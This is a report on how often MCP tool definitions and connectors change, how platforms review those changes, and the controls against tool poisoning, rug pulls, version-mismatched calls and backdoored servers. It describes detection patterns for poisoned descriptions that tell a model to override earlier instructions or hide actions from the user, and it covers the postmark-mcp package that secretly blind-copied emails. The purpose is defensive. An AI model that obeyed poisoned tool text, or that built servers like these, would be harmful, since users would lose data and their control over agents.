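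## How often definitions change and who reviews the changes

Pinning and signing both still require someone to decide whether a changed definition is acceptable. Users can review the changes themselves if they are rare. If changes arrive every day, most users will approve them without reading them, and a company will need staff or software to review them. The best figures on how often definitions change date from 2026, but most measure something close to a tool definition rather than the definition itself.

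### What the official registry shows

The official MCP registry is a public catalogue of servers. Each entry lists a server's name, version, short description, and the packages or web addresses for using it. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (Bharti, 2026) compared 120 copies of the registry saved over 89 days, from 30 April to 28 July 2026. The copies include 19,099 servers.

| Time since the first copy | Entries with any change | Entries with a changed description |
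|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 11.9% | 3.3% |
| 60 days | 16.3% | 5.5% |
| 89 days | 19.1% | 6.9% |

The 30-day figures are the most reliable, because the 89-day ones rest on the small group of servers that were listed early on.

Three quarters of the servers never changed their entry during the study, and the busiest 5% produced 61% of all changes. On a typical day, about 1.5% of entries changed. If these changes had been spread randomly across servers, about 36% of entries would have changed within a month. The actual share was a third of that because the same entries kept changing.

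The description in these figures is the registry's summary of the server, which is limited to 100 characters, not the tool description that a model reads. A developer can rewrite every tool on a server without updating its registry entry, or raise the entry's version number when no tool has changed. The rate at which tool definitions change could therefore be higher or lower than 11.9%.

Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, took a census of the same registry in August 2026. It held 21,643 servers, of which 8,900 had published more than one version. Among those 8,900:

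- 51.1% had changed their description, packages or web addresses between versions.
- 40.6% had made at least one "silent" change, in which the identifiers stayed the same but the meaning or destination changed.
- 4.2%, or 370 servers, had moved a web address to a different host while keeping their name in the registry.

The first figure leaves out every server that had published only one version, so it looks much higher than Bharti's. As a share of the whole registry, it is 21%, close to the quarter of servers that changed in Bharti's study.

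Silent changes are also less alarming than they sound, because Kraishan counts any reworded blurb as one, and about nine in ten of the servers in that group had reworded theirs. The moves to a new host are more serious, since a user's data may then go to a computer that nobody has vetted. Kraishan calls them the closest thing to a rug pull that is visible in the registry, but expects most were routine migrations. Their effect also depends on the client. For example, Anthropic says that when a provider changes its server's address in Anthropic's directory, Claude users' existing connections keep using the old one.

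Among the servers that changed, half first changed on the day they were published. Kraishan infers that a review at installation is often out of date within hours, but this is true only for users who install a server on its first day, and most install later. In Bharti's study, the rate for servers followed for at least ten weeks fell from 20.2 changes per 1,000 server-days in the first week to 6.9 in the tenth. Waiting a few weeks before adopting a new server would avoid some of these early changes.

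Neither study could detect a rewritten tool definition. The registry doesn't record definitions, and none of the 72,606 version records in the census contains one.

### A scan that found no poisoning

Kraishan also fetched the source code of 14,353 servers and scanned it for eight kinds of weakness, including tool poisoning. The scan found no poisoned tool descriptions. If all 14,353 servers count as tested, the 95% upper limit on the true rate is 0.027%, or about four servers.

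That limit is too low because the scanner could check only the descriptions it extracted from the code, and it extracted tool declarations from 4,238 of the 13,051 code repositories. Counting only those 4,238 as tested raises the limit to about 0.09%.

Even the higher limit assumes that the scanner would have recognized a poisoned description. It looked for four patterns:

- orders to override earlier instructions
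- orders to hide actions from the user
- orders to read files of credentials before acting
- commands inside the kind of emphasis tags that published attacks use

The pattern search in the cross-framework study missed more than half of the study's attacks. Kraishan manually checked 294 of the scanner's findings and 120 files in which it had found nothing. This gave an accuracy figure for the other seven weaknesses but not for poisoning, for which the scanner had no findings.

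The scan also read published code, which may differ from what a remote server's operator is running. Kraishan could not fetch any code for a third of the registry's servers. A single scan also can't detect rug pulls that happen after it.

The count of zero shows that crude poisoning, of the kind in published demonstrations, is rare among open-source servers in the official registry. A server picked there at random is much more likely to have ordinary security faults than to be poisoned. Kraishan estimates that 6.8% of the scanned servers expose a network service without proper authentication.

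### Changes to the tools themselves

For changes to actual tools, the most detailed source is a benchmark of how well agents cope with them. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *MCPEvol-Bench*, collected 9,273 released versions of 515 servers. Of the tools in the servers' first versions, developers had modified 32.5% by the latest version and withdrawn another 22.1%. The six most common kinds of change were:

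- rewording a tool's description
- adding a tool
- rewording the description of an input
- adding an optional input
- replacing a tool with a new one
- rewording a tool's description and adding an optional input at the same time

All six give the model new text, as a rug pull does. The same six were the most common in both downloadable packages and remote servers, although developers of remote servers more often adjusted inputs without changing the tools themselves.

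The servers averaged 18 versions each, and Liu and colleagues kept only those that still ran, so these servers were probably better maintained than most. The comparison covers each server's first and latest versions, regardless of the time between them, so it doesn't give a monthly rate.

Changes made without malice can also make agents perform worse. Liu and colleagues had a model make five rounds of realistic changes to 123 servers, with instructions to preserve what the tools did. The scores of agents using GPT-5.4 then fell by 13.7%, and those of agents using Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell by 14.4%. In one case, the model added a sentence to the description of an input to a train-ticket tool, noting that another tool could look up station codes. The agent then looked up codes, searched only two stations and missed the other trains between the two cities. The added sentence was true, and a reviewer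 looking for malice would have approved it.

The evidence from real updates is harder to interpret. Liu and colleagues also tested 50 older versions of real servers, and the models scored 4% to 12% lower on them than on the current versions. They take this as confirmation that changes hurt agents, but scores were higher after the updates. Developers may have improved their tools over time, or the test tasks may have suited the current versions better.

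#### Live connectors in Claude and ChatGPT

PromptArmor's *Claude and ChatGPT Connectors Change Every 9 Minutes* comes closer to what users of commercial products receive. A connector is a ready-made link between an AI application and an outside service, such as Slack or Dropbox. From mid-May to the end of June 2026, PromptArmor tracked 2,517 connectors already live in the Claude and ChatGPT directories. In those six weeks, 931 (37%) changed in some way.

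| Change | Number |
|---|---|
| New tools on existing connectors | 1,686 |
| Tool descriptions rewritten | 1,127 |
| Tools that changed what inputs they accept | 664 |
| Connectors that began sending the model general instructions | 283 |
| Connectors that changed the address they communicate through | 50 |
| Read-only connectors that gained tools able to create, edit or delete | 21 |
| Individual tools reclassified from read-only to able to write | 12 |

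PromptArmor sells a service that monitors such changes, so it has a reason to make them sound alarming. The nine minutes in its title is an average across all the connectors combined. A single connector changed about once every 16 days on average, but the rate varied widely, and Datadog's connector alone had 310 changes. The 283 connectors with new instructions partly reflect the fact that ChatGPT had only just begun to accept them.

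Some of the changes were large. Dropbox's connector went from 8 tools to 24. The number that could write rose from 3 to 10, and the number marked as destructive rose from zero to four. Someone who approved the connector in May to find files would have had a rather different product by July. PromptArmor doesn't report finding a malicious change.

Many of the rewritten descriptions were probably corrections, since errors and omissions are common. *From Docs to Descriptions* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 10,831 MCP servers and found that 3,449 gave the wrong meaning for an input and 3,093 did not describe what a tool returns.

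### How many prompts a user would get

Suppose a user has ten servers, and the host asks for approval again whenever one of them changes. At Bharti's 30-day rate, the expected number of changed entries is

```
10 × 0.119 ≈ 1.2 a month
```

If the servers change independently, the chance that at least one does so in a given month is 1 − 0.881¹⁰, or about 72%. One or two prompts a month seems bearable. The answer depends heavily on what counts as a change, though:

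| What triggers a prompt | Prompts a month for ten servers |
|---|---|
| A changed registry blurb, counted once per server | 0.3 |
| Any changed registry entry, counted once per server | 1.2 |
| Every change to a registry entry | 4.4 |
| Any changed connector, counted once per connector | About 2.6 |
| Every new tool, rewritten tool description or changed set of inputs | About 10 |

The first three rows use Bharti's rates and the last two use PromptArmor's, assuming the changes were spread evenly over the six weeks. The last row is closest to what a host would face if it pinned every tool separately, and is about eight times the headline figure of 1.2.

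Few users would get the average number of prompts. A user whose ten servers all belong to the stable majority might go three months without one, while a user with Datadog's connector could get seven a day. New servers would also cause more prompts than old ones. Users tend to choose popular connectors from large companies, which seem to change more than the typical registry entry. A host could reduce the number of prompts by combining a server's changes into one request, but each request would then take longer to read.

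Reviewing changes is more manageable for a company because one reviewer's decision can apply to every employee. With 50 approved servers, the reviewer would face about 6 changed servers a month at Bharti's rate and about 13 at PromptArmor's, which one person could handle as part of their job. Asking each of 1,000 employees to make the same decisions would take far more time and probably produce worse decisions.

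#### Reviewing a whole registry

Bharti tested whether registry and directory operators, who have thousands of servers to track, could focus on rechecking the ones that change most often. Ranking servers by their past changes and rechecking the top 5% caught only about 20% of the known servers whose descriptions later changed. Past changes did predict future ones, but only 5% of servers had changed their description before, so there was little information for ranking the rest. Roughly half of the servers that changed were new arrivals with no history to rank.

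Bharti instead recommends rechecking a description whenever its digest changes and regularly rechecking the whole registry. In the last month of the study, about 39 descriptions changed each day. Rechecking all of the roughly 19,000 servers every week would add about 2,700 checks a day, which is practical for software but not for human reviewers.

A review that isn't tied to the exact text can go out of date unnoticed. Bharti runs an automated service that screens registry descriptions, and 747 of its 18,543 verdicts (4%) were for wording that the registry no longer published. About half of those were out of date from the start because the service was reading an old copy of the registry.

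### Which changes deserve a new prompt

A host that prompts the user to approve every change wastes their attention on corrected typos. It could instead prompt them only when a change lets the server do more, receive more data or avoid a check that the user was relying on.

| Change | Sensible response | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The server moves to another host, or a different publisher takes over | Ask, as for a new server | The user approved somebody else |
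| A new tool can write, delete or send | Keep it off until someone approves it | The earlier approval didn't consider it |
| A tool accepts a new input, especially free text | Ask | The input could carry private data to the server |
| A tool gains a read-only hint | Ask, or ignore the hint | The hint could turn off later confirmations |
| A description changes | Keep the old wording until someone has compared the two | The new text could redirect the model, but may well be a correction |
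| The server removes a tool or lists its tools in a different order | Don't ask | The server gains nothing |

Kraishan likewise argues that a registry should treat a change of host as a breaking release that requires the user to consent again.

Descriptions are the hardest part of a definition to review, because they change often and no mechanical rule separates a harmless rewording from a harmful one. In tests by Wang, Li and colleagues with several servers that did the same job, models picked the one with a well-written description 72% of the time, against a baseline of 20%. A supplier could therefore reword a description in an update to get models to choose its tool over a rival's, without adding any inputs. Automated scanning can flag the most suspicious changes for review first, but it misses too many attacks to show that the rest are safe.

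Keeping the old definition for a while is a reasonable compromise. The user can continue working, and the reviewer can review several changes together. It fails if the server no longer accepts calls in the old format. It also delays fixes, so a host should let the reviewer turn off a dangerous tool immediately without accepting its replacement.

### What a reviewer should see

A prompt that reads "This tool has changed. Allow?" gives the user nothing to judge. In the earlier example, the operator of `add` changed the tool so that it also took a note on what the numbers were for. A useful prompt would show the approved and current versions together:

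```
add, from calculator.example.com

Description
  approved:  Add two numbers.
  now:       Add two numbers. In "purpose", say what they are for.

Inputs
  new:       purpose (text, optional)

Effect: this server can now receive text from your conversation.
```

The last line matters most to someone who doesn't read schemas. The host's own software should write this explanation, because a dishonest server operator could describe the new input as a technical detail.

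The comparison, like a digest, has to cover every field the model or the client uses, and it should show invisible characters and long runs of spaces. It would also help a company's reviewer to see which other servers the same agents use, because one server's description can change how agents use another server's tools.

Reviewers won't find every problem by reading a new definition. The train-ticket description, for example, looked helpful but still broke the task. A company that depends on certain workflows could run a few of its own test tasks with the new definition before accepting it. This would catch some accidental damage and perhaps the occasional attack.

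### Who reviews changes on each platform

The large platforms take very different approaches:

| Platform | What happens to a changed definition | Who reviews it |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, published plugins | Held until it passes a check | OpenAI's software, and its staff on appeal |
| ChatGPT, a company's own connections | Frozen until an administrator refreshes it | The company's administrator |
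| Claude, connector directory | Updated without a new submission | Nobody on a fixed schedule, as of July 2026 |
| Visual Studio Code | Updated without a new trust prompt if the configuration is the same | Nobody, unless the user checks |
| Windows, as planned in 2025 | Not allowed while the server is running | Microsoft, through its requirements for servers |

#### OpenAI

Under OpenAI's earlier rule, which jbrodriguez ran into, developers had to submit a new version for review whenever they changed a published app's tools. One developer in the forum thread *Clarification on MCP Server URL and Versioning During ChatGPT App Update Submission* waited about two weeks for approval.

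The company has since replaced this rule with a faster one. According to OpenAI's *Upload and submit your plugin*, a new plugin with an MCP server still goes to a review team, and its developer must supply a test account, five tasks the plugin should complete and three it should decline. After publication, OpenAI scans the server every day. Changes that pass automated checks go live without further action by the developer. If a check flags a change to an existing tool, ChatGPT keeps using the approved definition. A new tool stays unavailable until it is approved, and one flagged tool doesn't necessarily delay the others.

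ChatGPT gives the model the definition that OpenAI scanned, so a server can't show the scanner one text and the model another. The drawback is that software now makes most of the decisions that reviewers used to make. The guide doesn't explain which changes can be released automatically or give error rates for the checks. It also doesn't mention telling users about a change or asking for their approval again.

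Companies that connect servers they chose themselves to ChatGPT still get the frozen copy described earlier, which changes only when an administrator updates it. According to OpenAI's *Connecting custom MCP servers in ChatGPT*, administrators on the Enterprise and Edu plans see a comparison of the old and new versions when an existing tool changes, and new tools are off by default.

ChatGPT doesn't notify administrators when a server has changed. A call can fail if the live server no longer accepts the old format, so administrators may find out only when employees report errors. A change compatible with the old format may cause no errors, so a company could keep using a faulty description long after the developer has corrected it.

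Administrators can also decide in advance what happens to tools that a supplier adds. For apps that support the setting, OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps* lists three choices: enable all new actions, enable only new read actions, or disable all new actions. Enabling only read actions would have stopped Dropbox's new write tools from becoming available automatically, if ChatGPT had classified them correctly.

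#### Anthropic

Developers can add, change or remove tools on a server listed in Anthropic's directory by updating the server, without a new submission. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Manage your listing after publishing* stated that there was "no scheduled re-review" and that Claude would pick up the new tools on the next connection. A reviewer does approve changes to the tool names displayed in the directory, but those names are part of the listing, not the definitions that the server sends to Claude.

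Anthropic promises both initial and ongoing reviews in its directory policy. The ongoing reviews may happen irregularly, perhaps after a complaint, so a user can't count on anyone having read the current definitions.

Labels in the directory show how closely Anthropic reviewed a connector when it was listed. Anthropic tested the tools in "Verified" connectors for quality and compatibility, while "Community" connectors received only a lighter screening. Anthropic says that verification is not a security audit and that a connector's tools can change afterwards. It advises users to watch for unexpected changes in how tools behave, which is hard to do without a record of the old definitions.

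Anthropic is stricter about plugins, which are packages of files that developers keep in a code repository. Each new version goes through the same validation and security scan as the first, and the directory keeps offering the last published version until the new one is ready. This is partly because a plugin's files have fixed versions that Anthropic can scan, while a remote server can send new text at any time. A platform that stores the definitions itself can also hold back changes from remote servers, as OpenAI does with its daily scans.

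#### Microsoft

Visual Studio Code prompts users to confirm that they trust a server before it first starts, and again if the server's configuration changes. As with Cursor after its 2025 fix, new tool definitions from the same address don't trigger a trust prompt. The editor's usual confirmations before individual tool calls still apply.

Microsoft's plans for MCP on Windows, announced in May 2025, were much stricter. Servers would have to carry a digital signature, declare the privileges they needed and undergo security testing, and they could not change their tool definitions while running. A developer who wanted to reword a description would presumably have to release a new signed version. The ban on runtime changes would stop a server from switching descriptions mid-session, but it could also rule out honest designs such as the login server described earlier.

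## Changes in behaviour behind an unchanged definition

Every review described so far examines the text of a tool definition, not the code that runs when the tool is called. If the developer of `add` changed the plus sign in its code to a minus sign, the stored digest would still match and the publisher's signature would still be valid, because neither is computed from the function's code.

### How often descriptions and code disagree

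A tool's definition can misdescribe its code from the start. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, used a language model to compare tool descriptions with code across 2,214 servers. Their program flagged 1,907 (11.2%) of the 17,030 tools for which it had both as inconsistent. About 35% of the servers had at least one flagged tool.

The true share is probably lower. In a hand-checked set of 400 real tools, the program found 192 of the 197 mismatches but also flagged 8 of the 203 accurate descriptions. If it raised false alarms at the same rate in the full survey, about a third of the flagged tools would have accurate descriptions, and the true share would be nearer 8%.

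The most common fault was a description that overstated what the code did. About a quarter of the cases were undisclosed side effects. One tool was described as converting PDF files locally, but it uploaded them to an outside service. Another was described as asking the user to confirm each order on a trading exchange, but its code placed the order immediately.

### Where behaviour can change

A tool that matches its description at approval can stop matching it later, and the change can happen in several places:

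| What changes | How it happens |
|---|---|
| The handler, the function that answers the call | A developer edits it, or the call reaches a copy of the server running another version |
| The installed package | An update or reinstallation brings in different code, sometimes from another supplier |
| The remote host | The operator installs new software or moves the service, as about 4% of the registry's multi-version servers did |
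| The server's policy | Someone changes its settings or access rules, or the code that enforces them |

The user of a local server can at least compare the handler and package on disk with earlier copies, whereas a change on a remote host leaves no trace on the user's machine. But some local servers load part of their code from an outside host each time they run. Shen and colleagues point out that an attacker who takes over that host can replace the code without changing the package.

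### Calls that change meaning

A model may prepare a call for one version of a server, and a different version may then run it. This can happen while a user is deciding whether to approve the call, when a client reconnects, or when an operator undoes an update. Kim and Kang (2026), in *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning*, reproduced the problem with official releases of several servers. They recorded the servers' outgoing requests locally, so no test created a real repository or cloud resource.

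#### Releases with different definitions

GitHub's MCP server has a tool for creating a code repository. If the call gives only a name, version 1.4 makes the repository private, but version 1.3 makes it public. A model that has read the 1.4 definition can therefore correctly omit the privacy setting when the user wants a private repository. If that call reaches version 1.3, the repository will be public, and any private code added to it will be exposed.

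Microsoft's Azure server had a similar reversal between two test releases. By default, the older release opens a resource to the public network, and the newer one keeps it off.

In both cases the definition changed along with the default, so comparing definitions could reveal the difference. But the comparison helps only if the same copy of the server supplies the definition and answers the call. Kim and Kang ran two old and two new copies of GitHub's server behind software that distributed requests among them. Whenever a call based on the new definition reached an old copy, the server requested a public repository. Sending all of a client's requests to the same copy prevented this, as did setting `private: true` in the call.

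They also tested the whole path using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Codex with an invented tool. While Codex held a call and waited for permission, the server changed the default recipient and sent a list-changed notification. Codex kept the arguments the model had already prepared, and all 12 held calls went to the new recipient. The test reproduced the fault from the earlier $5,000 payment example in a working product.

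#### Releases with the same definition

In three other cases, the relevant definition was identical before and after:

- An older release of MCP's reference Git server treated a specially written input as a command option and created a file. A newer release rejected the same call in all three trials.
- The database server DBHub let a call change a database in read-only mode. A later release blocked it in all five trials.
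- After a reconnection, a request to OpenClaw for the current task list returned a task from a different session in all three trials.

Fetching the definition again or checking a digest or signature would not have helped here. The Git and DBHub cases involve security flaws that the developers had already fixed, so the danger is that a rollback or a leftover old copy brings them back. Kim and Kang chose these cases to show that the fault exists, so the cases are not evidence of how often it occurs.

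### Tying a call to its version

Kim and Kang's remedy, formation-consistent dispatch, ties each call to the version of the server whose definition the model read:

1. A gateway in front of the server attaches a signed credential to each tool definition, naming the exact version behind it.
2. The host stores the credential with that copy of the tool list and shows the model only the ordinary definition.
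3. When the model produces a call, the host attaches the credential from the list the model read, even if it has since fetched a newer one.
4. The gateway sends the call to that version. If the version is no longer available, it normally refuses the call, and the model has to prepare a new one.
5. A final check confirms the program's identity just before the action takes effect.

Refusing every call whose version has gone is safe but wasteful, since many calls mean the same thing in both versions. The host can therefore record one acceptable replacement when the model forms the call. The replacement may take over only after the original version has fully retired, and only if this condition holds for that particular call:

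```
actual effects ⊆ predicted effects ⊆ permitted effects
```

The symbol ⊆ means "contained in". Software predicts the effects from the replacement's source code and checks that the user permitted all of them. The prediction relies on a human-reviewed profile of how the code handles its inputs. If the user permits only a private repository, version 1.3 fails the test when the GitHub call omits the privacy setting but passes when the call includes `private: true`.

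The researchers formed both kinds of call under version 1.4, retired that version and left 1.3 as the only replacement. They repeated each call three times:

| Policy | Completed, privacy stated | Completed, privacy omitted | Public repositories requested | Calls needing new approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact version only | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 | 6 |
| Replacement allowed for every call | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 | 0 |
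| Formation-consistent dispatch | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 | 3 |

Six calls are only a demonstration, but the broader test of the profiles was also encouraging. Four profiles covered 32 official releases, 29 of which needed no new work. The system passed the other three, all DBHub releases with reorganized code, to a human reviewer.

The checks added less than half a millisecond per call on one machine and about 10 milliseconds on a three-machine cluster. With 32 running at once, the cluster handled about 63% as many requests as it did without the protection.

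The scheme protects users from reaching the wrong version of an honest server. It does little against a dishonest operator, because the operator decides which program, settings and dependencies make up a version and vouches that they match the definition. The scheme also needs a host and a gateway that both support it, since the credentials are a research extension to MCP.

### The postmark-mcp backdoor

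In September 2025, the security company Koi found a supplier deliberately exploiting the gap between a tool's definition and its code. The package `postmark-mcp`, on the public JavaScript collection npm, let agents send email through the Postmark service. Its developer had copied Postmark's own open-source server, and the package worked properly up to version 1.0.15. Version 1.0.16 added a single line that blind-copied every email to the developer's address.

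Koi reports that nothing else changed, so the tool definitions presumably stayed the same. The agent called the tool to send an email, the email arrived, and the tool returned a success message.

In its *Security Alert*, Postmark said it had no involvement with the package and had never published its MCP server on npm. *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in the public vulnerability database OSV, also identifies 1.0.16 as the version in which the package turned malicious.

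Koi's estimate of the damage is little more than a guess. It counted 1,500 downloads a week and guessed that a fifth were in active use, which gave about 300 affected organizations and 3,000 to 15,000 copied emails a day. According to The Hacker News (2025), total downloads came to 1,643. Koi also described the danger of a tool that behaves well for months, but The Hacker News reports that the developer uploaded this package on 15 September and released the malicious version two days later. The developer later deleted the package from npm, but copies already installed kept running.

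Several ordinary checks would have caught the backdoor, though most checks on the tool's definition or its answers would not:

| Check | Likely result |
|---|---|
| Compare tool definitions with a stored digest | Missed, if the definitions stayed the same |
| Ask Postmark whether the package was genuine | Caught before installation |
| Stay on a fixed earlier version | Avoided, but no help to someone who first installed 1.0.16 |
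| Compare the code of each release with the last | Caught; Koi's software flagged the new release |
| Ask the user to approve each email | Missed, because the package added the address after approval |
| Compare the tool's answers with earlier ones | Missed, because the email still went out normally |
| Block connections to unfamiliar hosts | Probably missed, because the copies went out through Postmark |
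| Inspect the recipients in Postmark's email logs | Caught, but only after the first theft |

Checking who published a package protects users from impostors, but not from an attacker who compromises the genuine package. OSV's *MAL-2025-190909* (2025) lists three malicious versions of `@postman/postman-mcp-server` from November 2025 and links them to the Shai-Hulud attacks on established npm packages. A user who confirmed that the package belonged to the software company Postman could still have installed one of these versions.

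### Identifying a tool by its answers

Another approach is to test what a tool does. *ProbeID* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that makes test calls, or probes, to a tool and compares the answers with those the tool gave when it was approved.

At approval, ProbeID generates up to 512 valid inputs from the tool's schema and records the answers. It removes details that normally vary, such as timestamps, and puts the fields in a standard order. Before the agent uses the tool, ProbeID repeats a secret selection of the same calls. It scores each pair of answers from 0 (the same) to 1 (completely different) and accepts the tool if

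```
average difference ≤ s + √( ln(2/δ) / 2m )
```

Here *s* is how much the genuine tool's answers differed between two recordings, *m* is the number of test calls and *δ*, normally 0.05, limits the risk of error. The square root allows for chance, and is 0.24 with 32 calls and 0.06 with 512. With a single call it is 1.36, more than the largest possible difference, so the tool always passes.

If `add` began subtracting, almost any set of test calls would reveal the change. If it gave wrong answers for one input in twenty, 32 calls would include at least one wrong answer about 81% of the time. But one or two wrong answers in 32 would leave the average far below 0.24, so ProbeID would still accept the tool.

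#### Drift over 77 days

Chen and colleagues recorded the answers of 59 tools on 16 public servers and repeated the same calls eleven times over 77 days. The recorded version of every server stayed the same throughout. Even so, seven tools changed by more than their normal variation:

| Tools | What changed | Apparent cause |
|---|---|---|
| Three weather tools | Readings and forecasts | New weather data |
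| One tool recommending Amazon cloud documentation | Its recommendations, which had changed completely by day 55 | The service behind it, for reasons the researchers could not identify |
| Two file tools and one demonstration tool | The wording of error messages | Reinstallation at the same server version |

The reinstallation shows that the code a server runs can change while its version number stays the same. The servers depended on a software kit that accepted any release of a validation library across two major versions, so reinstalling the same server could bring in a different release of the library. In this case only the error messages changed, and the researchers found no evidence of malice in any of the seven.

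They later applied one version of the acceptance test to the final recordings, with at most 32 calls per tool. It rejected three of the seven changed tools and accepted the other four. Three of those four had only one recorded test call, and the fourth varied too much to judge. The test also rejected one unchanged tool because of a timeout.

#### Changes it refused and accepted

In a separate experiment, an agent worked on 16 tasks with servers that sometimes returned wrong values behind identical definitions. Without ProbeID, 93 of the 1,476 calls that the researchers could check returned wrong values, affecting 15 tasks. With up to 512 test calls per check, ProbeID refused 102 calls and let 20 wrong values through, affecting 9 tasks. It refused no calls when the servers were genuine.

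All 20 came from two tools whose test calls never reached the altered behaviour. One tool calculated a property of a stored matrix, but the test calls named matrices that didn't exist, so the genuine and altered servers returned the same error. The benchmark rated every task a success whether or not the values were wrong, so an apparently finished task was no evidence that the tools had worked correctly.

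Requiring answers to match exactly, with at most 32 test calls per check, did about as well with roughly a fifteenth as many test calls. It let through 22 wrong answers, which affected 8 tasks.

The researchers also tried altered versions of 22 local, read-only tools. With all 512 test calls, ProbeID rejected every tool whose answers were all wrong, but it accepted 14 of the 22 when only one input in twenty triggered a wrong answer.

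ProbeID also refused legitimate updates. When an update added a field to the answers, it refused 5 of the 7 local tools affected. When an update reworded error messages, it refused every tool whose answers changed. It accepted updates that only reordered fields. The researchers added a stricter test after seeing these results, which caught the rare wrong answers but also refused every legitimate update that changed an answer. Like a digest, ProbeID can detect a change, but someone else has to judge whether the change is acceptable.

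#### Side effects and changing data

Testing a tool means running it, so probing an email tool could send real emails. Chen and colleagues limit their tests to read-only tools or to a sandbox that they can reset. They showed why resetting matters with a counter that increased at every call. In a shared session, even the genuine server failed the test, because its count had risen since the recording. With a fresh copy for each test, ProbeID identified the server correctly every time. The user of a remote server usually can't reset it and would need the operator to provide a test environment.

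Tools with constantly changing data are hard to test. One weather tool's answers varied so much that the standard test accepted a replacement that altered every answer. A full check of a weather tool also took about four minutes, compared with less than a second for a local tool.

ProbeID also can't detect effects that never appear in an answer, such as the blind copies that `postmark-mcp` sent. An attacker who recognizes the test calls can answer them correctly and misbehave the rest of the time. And if the server was already misbehaving when ProbeID recorded its answers, ProbeID will compare later answers against that misbehaviour.

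### Monitoring ordinary calls

A monitor can avoid extra calls by checking the answers the agent receives in normal use. In *TrustShiftProbe*, Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues (2026) built one called SHIELD. They tested it on servers that gave accurate answers at first and later withheld or falsified information, without any change to their tool definitions or permissions.

During the honest period, SHIELD learns what normal answers look like. It then checks for missing fields, unusual numbers and other deviations, and can use a language model to judge whether an answer is plausible. Across six models, it reduced the attacks' average success rate from 69.5% to 42.7%. It wrongly flagged 7.7% of honest answers.

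The monitor was weakest against servers that stopped supplying data. It could detect an empty answer but couldn't restore the missing data, so these attacks still succeeded almost every time. Among the attacks that falsified answers, the hardest to stop returned genuine data about the wrong thing, such as a different company's share price. These still succeeded 74% of the time because the answers looked normal. A server that is malicious from its first call would also corrupt the pattern SHIELD learns.

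### What each control covers

None of these methods covers every change, and the protection depends heavily on whether the server is local or remote:

| Control | Local server | Remote server | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Package pinning | Keeps the same code, if it also fixes every dependency | Covers only software on the user's machine | Code that was already bad, or that the server loads while running |
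| Signed builds | Show who built the package and from what source | Don't normally show what the operator is running | A malicious publisher, or an attacker who controls the build |
| Behavioural probes | Suit read-only tools and resettable sandboxes | Suit read-only tools; others need a test environment | Rare errors, hidden side effects and recognizable tests |
| Limits on permissions | Can restrict files, programs and network access | Can restrict what the server may do in the user's accounts | Misuse of permitted access, and false answers |

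Package pinning works only if the user records the exact versions of the server and every library. Doing so would have prevented the changed error messages in the ProbeID study, but it also keeps old security flaws in place until someone approves an update.

A signed build also links a package to its source code and the system that built it. Kim and Kang suggest that operators also sign a list of a server's settings, dependencies and outside services, since any of these can change what a call does. But Kraishan found that MCP's ecosystem largely lacks signing and proof of origin. For a remote server, the client would also need remote attestation, in which the operator's computer supplies cryptographic evidence of the software it is running.

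Limits on permissions are the most useful of the four when the user can't inspect the code. Shi and colleagues recommend sandboxes, restrictions on outgoing connections and confirmation before consequential actions. Cutting off network access would have stopped the supposedly local PDF converter from uploading files. But a limit only helps if it blocks the action that causes the harm. A tool that needs to send email can misuse that permission, as `postmark-mcp` did, and a sandboxed tool can still return false answers. A remote calendar server with a read-only credential can't delete the user's appointments, however its code changes, but it can still copy or misreport them.
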